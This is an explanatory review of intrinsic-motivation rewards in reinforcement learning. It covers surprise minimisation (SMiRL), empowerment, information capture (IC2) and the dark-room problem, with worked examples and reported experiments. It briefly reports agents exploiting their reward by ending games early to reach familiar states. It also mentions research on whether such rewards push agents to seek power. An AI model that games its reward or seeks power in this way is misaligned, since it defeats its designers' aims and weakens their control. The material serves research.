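# Seeking Predictability and Seeking Control: Surprise Minimisation, Empowerment and Related Intrinsic Motivations

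## What is an agent that seeks predictability, and what is one that seeks control?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and normally a person decides what earns it, such as points in a game or metres walked by a robot. Intrinsic motivation covers rewards that the agent computes from its own experience or abilities. The term comes from psychology, where it describes creatures that explore, learn and grow without any external reward (Kiefer, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*). One family of intrinsic rewards favours an agent when what happens to it is predictable. Another rewards it for being in a position to make many different things happen, which researchers usually call control. An agent's scores on the two can be completely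 different. For example, an agent in a sealed, empty cell would have a perfect score for predictability and a score of zero for control.

### Learning without a task

An agent repeatedly observes its world and acts on it. The state is the full description of the world at one moment, and the observation is the part of it that reaches the agent's sensors. The policy is the rule that turns past observations into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. After the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, partly because of the action and partly because of causes independent of it. In the computer game Tetris, the state is the board plus the falling piece, the actions shift or turn that piece, and the game supplies another random piece whatever the player does.

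An agent "seeks" predictability only in the sense that it is rewarded for predictability, and training makes actions that led to more reward more frequent. A programmer could give a Tetris agent a task reward for each completed row. To train the agent without a task reward, the programmer writes a formula that calculates reward only from things like how often the agent has encountered similar boards, then uses the same learning procedure.

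One reason to build agents that seek predictability or control is that task rewards often carry too little information to guide learning. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a general-purpose agent should understand its surroundings before anyone gives it a job. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives an older, biological version of the argument. It asks whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people say yes at once, without working through how their lives might go with and without one. Evolution provides feedback on decisions late and rarely, so an animal benefits from having a local substitute for that feedback, such as pain, curiosity or a liking for being prepared.

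### Surprise, entropy and information

The surprise of an event under a model is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. Surprise is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If a model assigns heads a probability of 90%, heads has 0.15 bits of surprise and tails has 3.32. An event with a probability of 100% under the model has zero surprise. This quantity is different from the feeling of surprise, and *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) attributes much confusion to the use of the same word for both.

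Entropy is average surprise. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, which is the average of the surprise of heads (0.15 bits) and tails (3.32 bits), weighted by their probabilities.

The state visitation distribution is the share of time that an agent spends in each state under a given policy. An agent that divides its time evenly among four rooms has a visitation entropy of 2 bits, and one that stays in one room has 0.

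A belief is the agent's probability distribution over what it cannot see directly. If a goat has gone behind a hill and is equally likely to have turned left or right, the agent's belief about its direction has 1 bit of entropy. Hoofprints that make "left" 90% likely reduce the entropy to 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone sets a lamp's switch to on or off by tossing a fair coin, and the lamp matches the switch nine times in ten. An observer who cannot see the switch has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, and one who can see it has 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the switch were disconnected.

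### Four things to reward

Rhinehart and colleagues imagine an agent in a field with trees, changeable weather and a goat that wanders out of view. This example is useful for comparing objectives.

Surprise minimisation rewards the agent for reaching states that are probable under a model of the states it has met so far. *SMIRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a learning algorithm. An agent that applies the rule to its camera images does well wherever plants, animals and weather vary least, and it doesn't need to act on any of them.

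Information capture rewards low entropy in the agent's beliefs pooled over a whole episode, while a milder objective rewards only certainty at each moment. If an agent knows that a lamp switches on and off at every tick, its uncertainty at any given tick is zero, so the milder objective gives it no reason to interfere. Over the whole episode, however, the lamp is on half the time and off half the time, so the pooled beliefs have 1 bit of entropy. The agent can remove that bit only by stopping the switching. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore expect an agent rewarded for information capture to look for the goat in the field and then build a fence around it.

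Empowerment is the largest mutual information that the agent could create between its actions and its later observations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* in 2005, defining it as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's "actuation channel". Because it measures what the agent could do, a lamp that always responds to its switch gives a person standing beside it 1 bit of empowerment, even if that person never touches the switch. In the field, a good spot would be the gate of the goat's pen with the latch in reach, whether the goat was in or out. Salge and colleagues explain that empowerment ranks states once the agent knows how its immediate surroundings work, and that an agent can score well while knowing little else, so empowerment is not a drive to explore.

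State-entropy maximisation rewards the agent for spreading its visits as evenly as possible over all states. Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, describes it as a way to explore, and to gather data before training on a task, when there is no external reward. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) gives an early method, which estimates how often the current mixture of policies visits each state, sets a new reward from that estimate, finds a policy that does well on that reward, adds it to the mixture and repeats. When the objective is entropy, the reward for a state equals its surprise under the current visits, up to a constant. The agent therefore gets the most reward in states it has rarely visited, and its reward is the surprise minimiser's with the sign reversed.

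### Where the wish for predictability comes from

A living body survives only within narrow limits of temperature, salt, sugar and much else, so over its lifetime an animal occupies a tiny share of the states its matter could take. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water. An animal's visitation distribution therefore has low entropy, which means its average surprise is low.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston built the free-energy principle on this observation. It holds that living things persist by keeping to a limited set of states, the ones to be expected for a thing of that kind, and that perception, action and learning all serve this end. An organism cannot usually calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to add up every possible cause of what it senses. Free energy is a stand-in that it can calculate:

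free energy = surprise + (distance between the organism's guess about causes and the best possible guess)

The distance is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. An organism can lower free energy through perception, which improves the guess, or through action, which brings about the sensations it expects. Active inference is the theory of behaviour built on this idea. This work inspired Berseth and colleagues, who point out that people go to great lengths to shield themselves from surprise, building cities and houses and piping in water, gas and heat. They ask whether the same motive could lead an artificial agent to develop useful skills.

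### The dark room

One objection to the idea that living things avoid surprise is that they would then stay in an empty, unlit room, where almost nothing could surprise them. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark).

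Thornton puts it as a dilemma. Surprise depends on a model. If the model only records how often each raw sensation has occurred, the principle has the definite but absurd implication that an agent should find the least stimulating place and stay there. If the agent may have any model at all, the principle avoids this implication, but it looks true by definition because some model will make almost any behaviour count as surprise reduction.

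Friston's reply, now the standard one, is that evolution and development build expectations into a creature's body and brain, and that surprise is measured against those expectations. Suppose a creature's built-in model expects light 90% of the time and darkness 10%. If the world outside matches that model, the creature's surprise averages 0.47 bits per glance. In the dark room every glance shows darkness, so its surprise is 3.32 bits each time. The creature should therefore leave, even though the room's own entropy is zero, lower than the world's. A creature that expected darkness 90% of the time would have a surprise of only 0.15 bits per glance in the room and could stay. Friston, Thornton and Clark mention real examples called troglophiles, animals that have evolved to live in caves.

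This seems right as an account of why people don't sit in cupboards, but the explanation now depends on the agent's model. Thornton makes this objection with four imaginary camera robots at a football match. Each minimises surprise, and each detects a pink blob in the corner of its image. The first expects blobs more than anything else, so it does nothing. The second crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline. The third expects texture everywhere and roams the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth has roughly human expectations about football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. Friston replies that selection would eliminate the bad models, since only one has the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark objects that the niche and the period of time still have to be specified, and that many different creatures survive in the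 same wood.

Friston agrees that it is a tautology to say that agents which frequent unsurprising states are often in those states, and he compares it with the tautology people find in natural selection. But he claims that the next step has content, because an organism can keep its free energy low only if it perceives, that is, infers the causes of its sensations. Later defenders have been relaxed about the charge of tautology. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), for example, calls the free energy principle almost tautological and likens it to the principle of least action in physics, which nobody expects to be falsifiable by itself.

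Sun and Firestone revived the objection in 2020, arguing that the standard replies leave the theory untestable. Seth, Millidge and colleagues gave a different answer in *Curious Inferences*: an agent that wants little surprise over the long run has to reduce its uncertainty now, so it will leave the room to find things out, even if that means more surprise for a while. They tie this to expected free energy, a score for plans that includes a term for information gained, and say it yields testable predictions, for instance about eye movements. They concede that it may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

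The 2012 reply is much less reassuring for artificial agents, because evolution has given them no expectations. A designer can build some in, but Kiefer remarks that in active-inference models these work in practice much like an ordinary reward. If the agent instead learns its model from whatever it encounters, an agent in a dark room soon comes to expect a dark room. Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that in a chaotic world with one small, reliable niche, an agent could minimise surprise by hiding there and refusing to look out. The agent's environment may prevent this idleness. Berseth and colleagues work with unstable environments, which grow more disordered unless the agent acts skilfully, so doing nothing does not keep surprise low.

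### Three meanings of "control"

*Information is Power: Intrinsic Control via Information Capture* and the 2005 paper *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* use the word "control" in different senses.

Regulation means keeping some part of the world within a narrow range. The agent that fences in the goat regulates the goat's position, and a thermostat regulates temperature. The less that part varies, the better the regulation.

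Influence is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, and empowerment measures it. A thermostat that keeps a house at 20 degrees all winter is regulating the temperature. If its dial has sixteen settings, the person beside it, who could have chosen any of sixteen temperatures, has 4 bits of influence. This assumes a thermometer that can tell the temperatures apart, since an effect the agent cannot sense does not count. An agent's influence also depends on which effects one chooses to include. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state that matter.

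Power is the ability to achieve many different goals, including when others resist. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) starts from average optimal value, which is how well the best policy for each of a range of possible reward functions would do from a given state, averaged over those functions. The paper then refines that average into its measure of power. The measure leaves out resistance because the setting has only one agent.

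Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an agent can have a great deal of influence and attain none of its goals. For example, a prisoner who can set a lamp to any of sixteen colours has 4 bits of influence, while a prisoner with no lamp but a working door latch has 1 bit, yet anyone who wants to get out would choose the latch. The paper also describes another failure, which a lift in a four-storey building can illustrate. Suppose someone rewires the buttons so that each reliably leads to a wrong floor. The buttons still produce four distinguishable outcomes, and an observer who knew the wiring could still tell from each stop which floor the passenger had wanted. All 2 bits are intact, but a passenger who keeps pressing the button labelled with the floor they want never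 gets there.

Writers on these objectives often switch between senses of control without saying so. Rhinehart and colleagues motivate information capture with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that watches gas molecules and opens and closes a small door to gather them on one side of a container. This makes the gas more orderly, that order can be used to do work, and the ability to do work gives control over the environment. The argument starts with control as regulation and ends with control as influence. Physics supports that step for a gas in a box, but extending it to a goat in a field is an analogy that needs its own evidence.

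We need to distinguish these senses to answer two questions. The first is whether an agent must control its world, either by regulating it or by having influence over it, to make it predictable, or whether it can earn the same reward by hiding and looking away. The second is whether a reward for predictability or for influence makes an agent cautious or pushes it to seek power.

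## What do agents do when they are rewarded only for avoiding surprise?

An artificial agent without inherited expectations needs some other standard for what counts as surprising. SMiRL, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, uses the agent's own recent past. Berseth and colleagues released the algorithm in 2019 and published a revised account in 2021, with tests on video games and simulated robots. The agents were not rewarded for playing well or staying upright, but most of them learned to do so. They did so partly because of the reward for avoiding surprise and partly because of which environments the experimenters chose and how they set up each run.

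### How the algorithm works

An episode is one run of an environment from start to finish. SMiRL treats each episode as a lifetime, so the record of past states starts afresh every time. Within an episode the same loop repeats:

1. The agent acts, and the environment moves to a new state.
2. The program works out how probable that state is under a model of the states met earlier in the episode. The logarithm of this probability is the reward.
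3. The program adds the new state to the record and refits the model.
4. The policy picks the next action from the current state, the model's parameters and the number of steps so far.

After a batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it collects more of this reward.

The Tetris version is simple enough to follow by hand. The board is four columns wide and ten rows high, and each piece has three squares. The model is a list of forty numbers, one per cell, and each number θ is the share of earlier boards in which that cell held a block. The reward for a new board is

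reward = sum over all cells of (log θ if the cell is full, log (1 − θ) if it is empty)

If a cell held a block in nine of the last ten boards, the surprise is 0.11 nats if it is full again and 2.30 nats if it is empty. Taken literally, the formula gives a log probability of minus infinity the first time any cell fills, so working code has to keep the estimated probabilities away from 0 and 1.

For the robots, and for games where the agent sees an image, the model stores an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each joint reading or pixel s. The reward, leaving out a constant, is

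reward = − sum over all readings of (log σ + (s − μ)² / 2σ²)

The squared term penalises a reading that is far from its average. The log σ term penalises a reading that has varied a lot during the episode, so the agent also gains by keeping each reading within a narrow range.

The policy receives the model's parameters because reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the problem is Markovian, meaning that what happens next, including the reward, depends only on the current state and action. SMiRL's reward breaks this assumption, since the same Tetris board can earn a high or low reward depending on which boards came earlier in the episode. The parameters and the step count summarise that history, so adding them to the state makes the problem Markovian again, and standard algorithms keep their usual convergence properties.

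### Why familiar states mean low entropy

The link between this reward and entropy is a general fact about models:

average surprise under a model = entropy of what really happens + mismatch between the model and reality

The mismatch is never negative, so average surprise is never less than entropy. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a model gives heads a probability of 50%, the average surprise is 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits is the coin's entropy and 0.53 bits is mismatch. Berseth and colleagues apply this inequality at every time step and add up the results, so the total surprise over an episode is an upper bound on the summed entropy of the visited states. Because total reward is the negative of total surprise, an agent that collects more reward lowers this bound.

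The argument assumes that the history of one episode is a fair sample of the states the policy visits. Suppose a coin toss at the start of each episode puts the agent in one of two sealed rooms. The agent's location has 1 bit of entropy across episodes, but within any episode the agent soon experiences almost no surprise. SMiRL therefore rewards the agent for staying within a narrow range of states during each episode, even if that range differs from one episode to the next.

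The simple models also record how often states occur but not their order, so a state counts as predictable if it has occurred often. A lamp that switches on or off at every tick therefore produces 1 bit of surprise at every observation, even though its pattern is regular.

### Accepting surprise now for less later

The states the agent visits change the model that scores its later states, so a policy that aims for the highest total reward may begin by going somewhere unfamiliar. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that builds a shelter. Building exposes the robot to new states, but conditions inside the shelter are much more stable than those outside.

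An agent that minimises surprise over many steps may accept more surprise now in exchange for less later. Suppose an agent has watched twelve moments of weather, three each of sun, rain, wind and snow, and has never entered a nearby hut. Its model starts every count at one, so that nothing has zero probability. Each kind of weather then has a probability of 4 in 17, or 2.1 bits of surprise, and the inside of the hut has a probability of 1 in 17, or 4.1 bits. An agent that looked only one step ahead would stay outside. But each moment in the hut makes the next one less surprising. The sixth moment carries 1.9 bits of surprise and the twentieth 0.8, while the weather outside stays at a little over 2. Entering the hut therefore leads to less total surprise if at least about eleven steps remain.

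### Games and robots in unstable environments

The agent in this example gains by moving only because the weather keeps changing, which makes its environment unstable. Many standard test environments are stable, because the agent stays close to where it started unless it takes a coordinated series of actions. A SMiRL agent can score well in those environments by doing nothing. The team deliberately chose unstable environments, so its experiments test what the reward produces when doing nothing does not work.

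For comparison, the team trained agents on two rewards that favour novelty. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) rewards an agent for reaching states that a learned model predicts badly. Random network distillation (RND) trains a neural network to copy the output of a fixed one, and rewards the agent for reaching states where the copy is still inaccurate, which are mostly unfamiliar ones. The team also trained an "oracle" agent on each game's real reward. The game results are averages over six training runs with different random seeds.

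In Tetris, after 3,000 epochs (rounds of training), the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and never died. It matched an oracle, an agent penalised one point whenever a column reached the top. Clearing rows reduces surprise because nearly empty boards look much alike, whereas a growing pile keeps filling cells that used to be empty. Berseth and colleagues suggest that SMiRL's reward is the better learning signal because it changes with every piece, while that oracle's changed only when it lost. As training went on, the ICM and RND agents made increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their game scores fell.

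The next two tests used VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. In *TakeCover*, the agent can only move left or right while a growing number of enemies throw fireballs at it. In *DefendTheLine*, enemies can also advance, and the agent has a gun with limited ammunition. SMiRL agents learned to dodge the fireballs. In an earlier version of the work, Berseth and colleagues wrote that these agents performed almost as well in *TakeCover* as an agent trained on the task reward. The novelty-seeking agents again got worse with training.

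The robot was a simulated humanoid that moved in two dimensions. In *Cliff*, it started in a random pose, sliding towards an edge at 1 metre per second. In *Treadmill*, it stood on a small platform that moved backwards at the same speed. In *Pedestal*, it stood on a thin column while random forces pushed its limbs and boxes of various sizes hit it. Over twelve seeds, SMiRL reduced the share of episodes with a fall in all three tasks. The robot learned to brace itself at the cliff edge, balance on the pedestal and jump forward on the treadmill. Novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill.

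The treadmill result is the weakest of these. SMiRL alone did not produce a good walking gait, and the robot stayed on longer when the team added a novelty bonus. The team also ran the robot tests with fixed-length episodes, so a fall no longer ended the run. Falls still decreased in *Cliff* and *Pedestal*, but in *Treadmill* the learning algorithm had difficulty optimising the reward.

### Dying to avoid surprise

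An agent rewarded only for avoiding surprise does not always learn to stay alive. The appendix to the 2021 paper reports that early in Doom training, SMiRL produced policies that ended the game as soon as possible, because this returned the agent to a familiar opening scene. In Tetris, agents could get the same result by quickly stacking pieces in a single tower. Ending the game early also limits the penalty in Tetris, because the reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so extra steps cannot raise the total.

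Berseth and colleagues prevented agents from avoiding surprise by ending an episode early. In Doom, they switched on "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable, so that training episodes ran to full length. In Tetris, they added "soft resets": when the pile reached the top, the board emptied, but the episode and the record of past boards continued. Losing a game then led to a full board, a sudden change and more pieces, all of which reduced the agent's reward.

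The perfect survival record in Tetris does not mean that SMiRL rewards survival itself. SMiRL penalises unfamiliar states, so death lowers the agent's reward only if the agent has to go through whatever follows. A living organism differs because it cannot return to a familiar starting state by dying.

### The safe room in HauntedHouse

*HauntedHouse*, a navigation game, tests whether agents will accept surprise early in an episode to reduce it later. The agent sees only the area around it. It starts on the left side of a map, pursued by enemies that cannot enter a safe room on the right. The doors on the way change position between episodes, so the agent has to search for them and encounters unfamiliar views as it does. Agents that reached the room had higher surprise early in the episode and much lower surprise later, which Berseth and colleagues call "delayed gratification".

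However, the SMiRL agent did not explore enough to find the room until the team added a bonus for reaching locations it had rarely visited. The two rewards can work together, despite seeming opposed, because the bonus measures novelty against everything the agent has done in training, while SMiRL measures surprise within the current episode. A room the agent has rarely visited in training can therefore become familiar within a few steps of an episode.

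The experiment supports only the claim that SMiRL's reward favours going to the safe room once an agent has found it, even when getting there has drawbacks. The reward gives a learner little help in discovering the room. The hut calculation also leaves discovery unexplained, because the agent in it already knew what the hut was like inside.

### Measuring instability with the entropy gap

Berseth and colleagues propose a measure of how unstable an environment is, which they also use to predict where SMiRL should do well. They estimate the entropy of visited states under a random policy, a novelty-seeking policy (RND) and SMiRL, and then add two differences:

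relative entropy gap = (RND − random) + (SMiRL − random)

In a stable environment, random behaviour already has low entropy, so SMiRL can reduce it only slightly while RND can raise it a lot, which makes the gap positive. The gap is negative in an unstable environment, where random behaviour has almost as much entropy as RND's novelty-seeking and only SMiRL differs much from random behaviour. The table gives the estimates for three of the team's own tests and six Atari video games.

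| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| *TakeCover* | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| *Assault* | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| *Carnival* | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| *River Raid* | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| *Gravitar* | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| *Berzerk* | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

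The three tests chosen for SMiRL all have clearly negative gaps, and the team expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games. Measuring the gap is a sensible idea, but the result is only a rough guide. The estimates average only three seeds, and measuring the gap requires training a SMiRL agent, so it cannot replace trying the method. The gap's size also depends on how many pixels or cells the model covers, so values of −43.4 for *DefendTheLine* and −10.4 for Tetris do not mean that *DefendTheLine* is four times as unstable.

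The gap also combines how much disorder one agent can remove with how much another can add. In *Gravitar*, SMiRL lowered entropy by more than twice as much as in Tetris, yet the gap is positive because RND raised entropy by even more. Neither amount shows whether removing disorder amounts to playing the game well. In *Assault*, which has the most negative gap in the table, the SMiRL agent hid on the left of the screen but was good at shooting ships.

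### What the agents controlled, and what they only avoided

Some of these behaviours are forms of regulation. The Tetris agent keeps the pile low, and the robot on the pedestal holds its own body in a narrow range of poses while the boxes continue to fly. In *Carnival*, the SMiRL agent reduces the number of moving objects on the screen.

Other behaviours avoid threats without reducing them. The *TakeCover* agent, which has no gun, steps out of the way of fireballs but doesn't affect how many arrive. In *HauntedHouse*, the agent moves to where the enemies cannot follow, and they remain as active as before. The reward is the same for both kinds of behaviour, so what an agent learns depends on which actions the environment offers and which of them lower surprise most easily.

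The result also depends on what counts as the state. The humanoid's state consists of its joint rotations and the velocities of its body parts, so a fall moves many of these values far from their averages. If the state had contained only the colour of the sky, falling would not have increased the agent's surprise. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that designers could specify tasks by choosing what the agent observes.

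The team also tried learning the description with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observation into a few numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Measuring surprise on those numbers sped up learning in *TakeCover*, *Cliff* and *Treadmill*. But the network keeps changing during training, and the policy does not receive its parameters. The same state can therefore earn a different reward later, so the convergence argument no longer strictly applies. The team found that this did no harm in practice.

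A designer can influence the agent even more directly by putting chosen states in its record before the episode begins. When Berseth and colleagues added a picture of a box or a checkerboard to the record before a game of Tetris, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble the picture. The added picture is an artificial version of the inherited expectations in Friston's reply to the dark-room problem. It also gives an algorithm that otherwise has no task a goal chosen by someone else.

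### Later tests of the method

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues reproduced the Tetris result with new code in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They trained surprise-minimising agents in the original Tetris environment with five seeds. The agents consistently survived to the 200-step limit and learned better than agents trained on the game's own reward. Berseth is one of the paper's authors, so the replication, though useful, is not fully independent.

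The same team built two grid worlds to show where the method succeeds and fails. In one, butterflies move at random and the agent can catch them. On a 32 by 32 map, surprise-minimising agents learned to catch butterflies, since a caught butterfly can no longer turn up in new places. On a 10 by 10 map, even a random agent caught most of them. In the other world, a maze where only the agent moves, the surprise minimiser learned to stand still. It also scored zero in the Atari version of *Freeway*, a game about crossing a busy road. Results were mixed in a set of simplified Atari games, partly because in several of them an agent trained on the real reward had about the same entropy as a random one. Hugessen and colleagues used these failures to argue for an agent that switches between lowering and raising surprise.

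Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, reported weaker results for SMiRL on small versions of the butterfly and maze worlds, using fifteen seeds. In the maze it almost never reached the exit. With butterflies it averaged 2.71 catches per episode, against 2.29 for a random walker and 3.26 for RND, even though SMiRL should have the advantage there. I would not put much weight on the butterfly figure, because Hugessen and colleagues had already found little difference between random and skilled behaviour on the small map, and the 2026 agents trained for only 250,000 steps, compared with 10 million for the 2024 agents. Furutanpey and Dustdar were also promoting their own method, which averaged 3.47 catches.

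Neither team reran the Doom or humanoid experiments. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) tried a SMiRL-style term in a maze with a predator. But they added it to a task reward and used a learned model's prediction error in place of surprise, so their result is only indirect evidence about agents that have no task.

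## What changes when the agent cannot see the whole world?

SMiRL assumes the agent can observe the states it is scored on. A robot with a camera sees only what is in front of it, so it can remove a moving object from its record by turning round. Rhinehart and colleagues designed Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2) for agents in this position. It bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, including the parts out of view. In their tests, IC2 agents looked for moving objects and stopped them, while agents that minimised the surprise of their camera images tended to hide. The results support rewarding beliefs instead of images, but the IC2 formula does not by itself rule out hiding.

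### When a calm view hides a disordered world

The state of the field always includes the goat's position, but an observation includes it only when the goat is in view.

In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) argue that this difference need not matter. They accept that an organism cannot directly lower the entropy of the hidden states around it, but claim that it can do so indirectly by lowering the entropy of its sensations. The claim assumes that the map from states to sensations is a diffeomorphism (a smooth, one-to-one map with a smooth inverse) and that sensations are equally sensitive to their causes across all the states the organism meets. A thermometer whose column rises one millimetre per degree meets both conditions, so keeping the column within a narrow range also keeps the temperature within one.

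Rhinehart and colleagues object that the one-to-one assumption fails for real agents, because they can perceive only what is within range of their sensors. Once the goat is behind the hill, the agent's view is the same whether the goat went left or right.

*Embodied inference and spatial cognition* gives a looser condition, which is that the senses leave little uncertainty about the hidden states. The reason is a general inequality for worlds with a finite number of states:

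entropy of the world ≤ entropy of the observations + uncertainty about the world that remains after observing it

Suppose a coin toss sets a lamp to on or off at every tick. If the agent faces a blank wall, its observations have zero entropy, but the lamp's state still has 1 bit, and the observations do nothing to reduce the agent's uncertainty about it. If the agent has to face the lamp, the last term is zero, and it can lower the entropy of its observations only by lowering the entropy of the lamp's state.

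Friston and Ao's claim is more plausible for the hidden states they describe, which belong to the agent's immediate surroundings and include temperature and physiological states. An animal cannot turn away from its own body temperature the way it can from an external object such as a goat.

Relying on observations is less risky for an agent that maximises entropy. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, prove that

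entropy of the world ≥ entropy of the observations − average noise in the observations

An agent with reliable sensors that observes great variety must therefore be visiting many different states. If it observes little variety, the inequality does not guarantee that the states it visits vary much. In the extreme case, every state produces the same observation, so all policies have the same observation entropy however much the states vary. *How to Explore with Belief* (2024), by the same researchers, studies exploration based on beliefs because the entropy of observations can differ greatly from that of the true states.

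### Certain beliefs and unchanging beliefs

A reward for certainty at each moment only requires the agent to keep track of the goat, while information capture also gives it a reason to build the fence. The two rewards are based on different kinds of entropy. Belief entropy is the agent's uncertainty at one moment. Latent visitation entropy is the entropy of the average of all its beliefs over an episode. ("Latent" refers to the model's own description of the world, since the agent has no access to the true one.) The two are related as follows:

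latent visitation entropy = average belief entropy + average distance of each belief from the average belief

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise from using the average belief in place of the current one. It is zero only when the two beliefs are identical.

Suppose the field has four corners, and at every tick the goat is equally likely to be in any of them, regardless of where it was before. An agent that watches the goat always knows where it is, so its belief entropy is 0. But its belief keeps jumping between corners, so the average distance is 2 bits. An agent that never looks always gives each corner a probability of 25%, so its belief entropy is 2 bits and the average distance is 0. Both agents have a latent visitation entropy of 2 bits. An agent that fences the goat into one corner and knows it is there has a latent visitation entropy of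 0.

### How IC2 tracks what is out of view

The agent starts with no description of the field or the goat, so the program has to learn one from images. It has four parts:

1. A latent state-space model turns the history of images and actions into a short code with 16 slots, each of which can take 16 values. At each step the model forecasts the next code from the previous code and the action, then corrects the forecast using the new image. It learns by reconstructing images from codes while keeping the corrected beliefs close to the forecasts. Information about an object out of view can stay in the code because it helps to predict later images.
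2. A record stores every belief from the current episode. The program averages them with equal weights to estimate the latent visitation distribution. As in SMiRL, this record starts afresh with each episode.
3. An exploration policy gathers experience for the model. Its reward is the disagreement among an ensemble of seven versions of the forecasting network, which is high where the model still has something to learn.
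4. A control policy chooses the actions that the experiments evaluate. It receives the model's current belief as input, so it can act on what the agent remembers as well as what it sees.

In each round, both policies collect 20 episodes. The model trains on all the data gathered so far, and each policy then updates using only its own new episodes.

The agent needs the exploration policy because it cannot be uncertain about an object that its model does not represent. If it had never met a goat, its beliefs would not include one, and it could earn a high reward by standing still. The method therefore uses novelty-seeking to learn what the world contains, and a different reward to decide what to do about it. The method also depends on the model's capacity, because an object that the model cannot represent has no effect on the reward, even if the agent has met it many times.

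### The rewards and what they leave out

Let q be the agent's current belief, a the average of its beliefs so far in the episode, and f the forecast made before the latest image arrived. Each formula is a sum over all latent states:

certainty = sum of q × log q

niche creation = sum of q × log a

IC2 = sum of q × (log a − log q)

infogain = sum of q × (log q − log f)

The infogain formula also averages over the previous states that the agent considered possible. Niche creation is in effect SMiRL applied to beliefs instead of states. Rhinehart and colleagues also tested the sum of niche creation and infogain.

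The table applies these formulas to the wandering goat. It gives the reward per tick, in bits, late in a long episode, assuming an accurate model. The first row shows surprise minimisation applied directly to what the agent sees.

| Reward | Never looks | Watches the goat | Fences it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise minimisation on observations | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Certainty | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −2 | −2 | 0 |
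| Infogain | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Niche creation + infogain | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Certainty does not reward fencing in the goat, because an agent that watches the goat is already certain. Infogain rewards the agent for watching something unpredictable, so the fence would end that reward. An agent can also gain information and end up less certain than before, if it gets the information by setting off chaotic events that it only partly understands.

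Niche creation is the only single reward in the table that is higher for the fence than for either alternative. It is also the closest match to the paper's stated aim of minimising latent visitation entropy, because it penalises both uncertainty and change. Its weakness is that watching earns no more than never looking, so an agent that has learned to find the goat but not yet to fence it in gets no extra reward.

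Adding infogain rewards that intermediate step, but sometimes too much. With this goat, the 2 bits gained by watching cancel the 2 bits lost through changing beliefs, so watching is as good as fencing. If the goat is less erratic, and at each tick either stays put or moves one corner clockwise with equal probability, watching gains only 1 bit and fencing is better again.

IC2 equals niche creation minus certainty, so it removes the penalty for being uncertain. Rhinehart and colleagues chose this to encourage exploration, because an agent free to hold broader beliefs might find a broader niche. But an agent whose beliefs are vague and never change gets the highest possible reward, the same as one that has built a fence. In this example, IC2 gives exactly the same scores as surprise minimisation on observations, including the top score for never looking. IC2 does penalise an agent that has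 seen the goat and then loses track of it, because its belief changes as it becomes vaguer, but the penalty fades once the belief settles. The formula therefore still has a version of the dark-room problem, and only experiments can show whether trained agents behave this way.

### Particles, a box and monsters

The team wanted environments where the agent saw only part of the world, could affect moving objects, and received images as input. Few standard tests had all three, so the team built some of its own.

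*TwoRoom* is a grid with an empty "dark" room on the left and a busy room on the right, where particles move and bounce off the walls. The agent can tag a particle within its view, which stops it permanently. The small version has 5 by 5 cells, two particles and a 3 by 3 view. The large one has 15 by 15 cells, five particles and a 5 by 5 view. Episodes last 100 steps.

In *OneRoomCapture3D*, the agent shares a large room with a bouncing box. It can freeze the box when nearby, or trap it against a wall. *DefendTheCenter* is a VizDoom game in which the agent stands in the middle of a circular arena while monsters approach. It can turn left, turn right or shoot, but cannot stay still.

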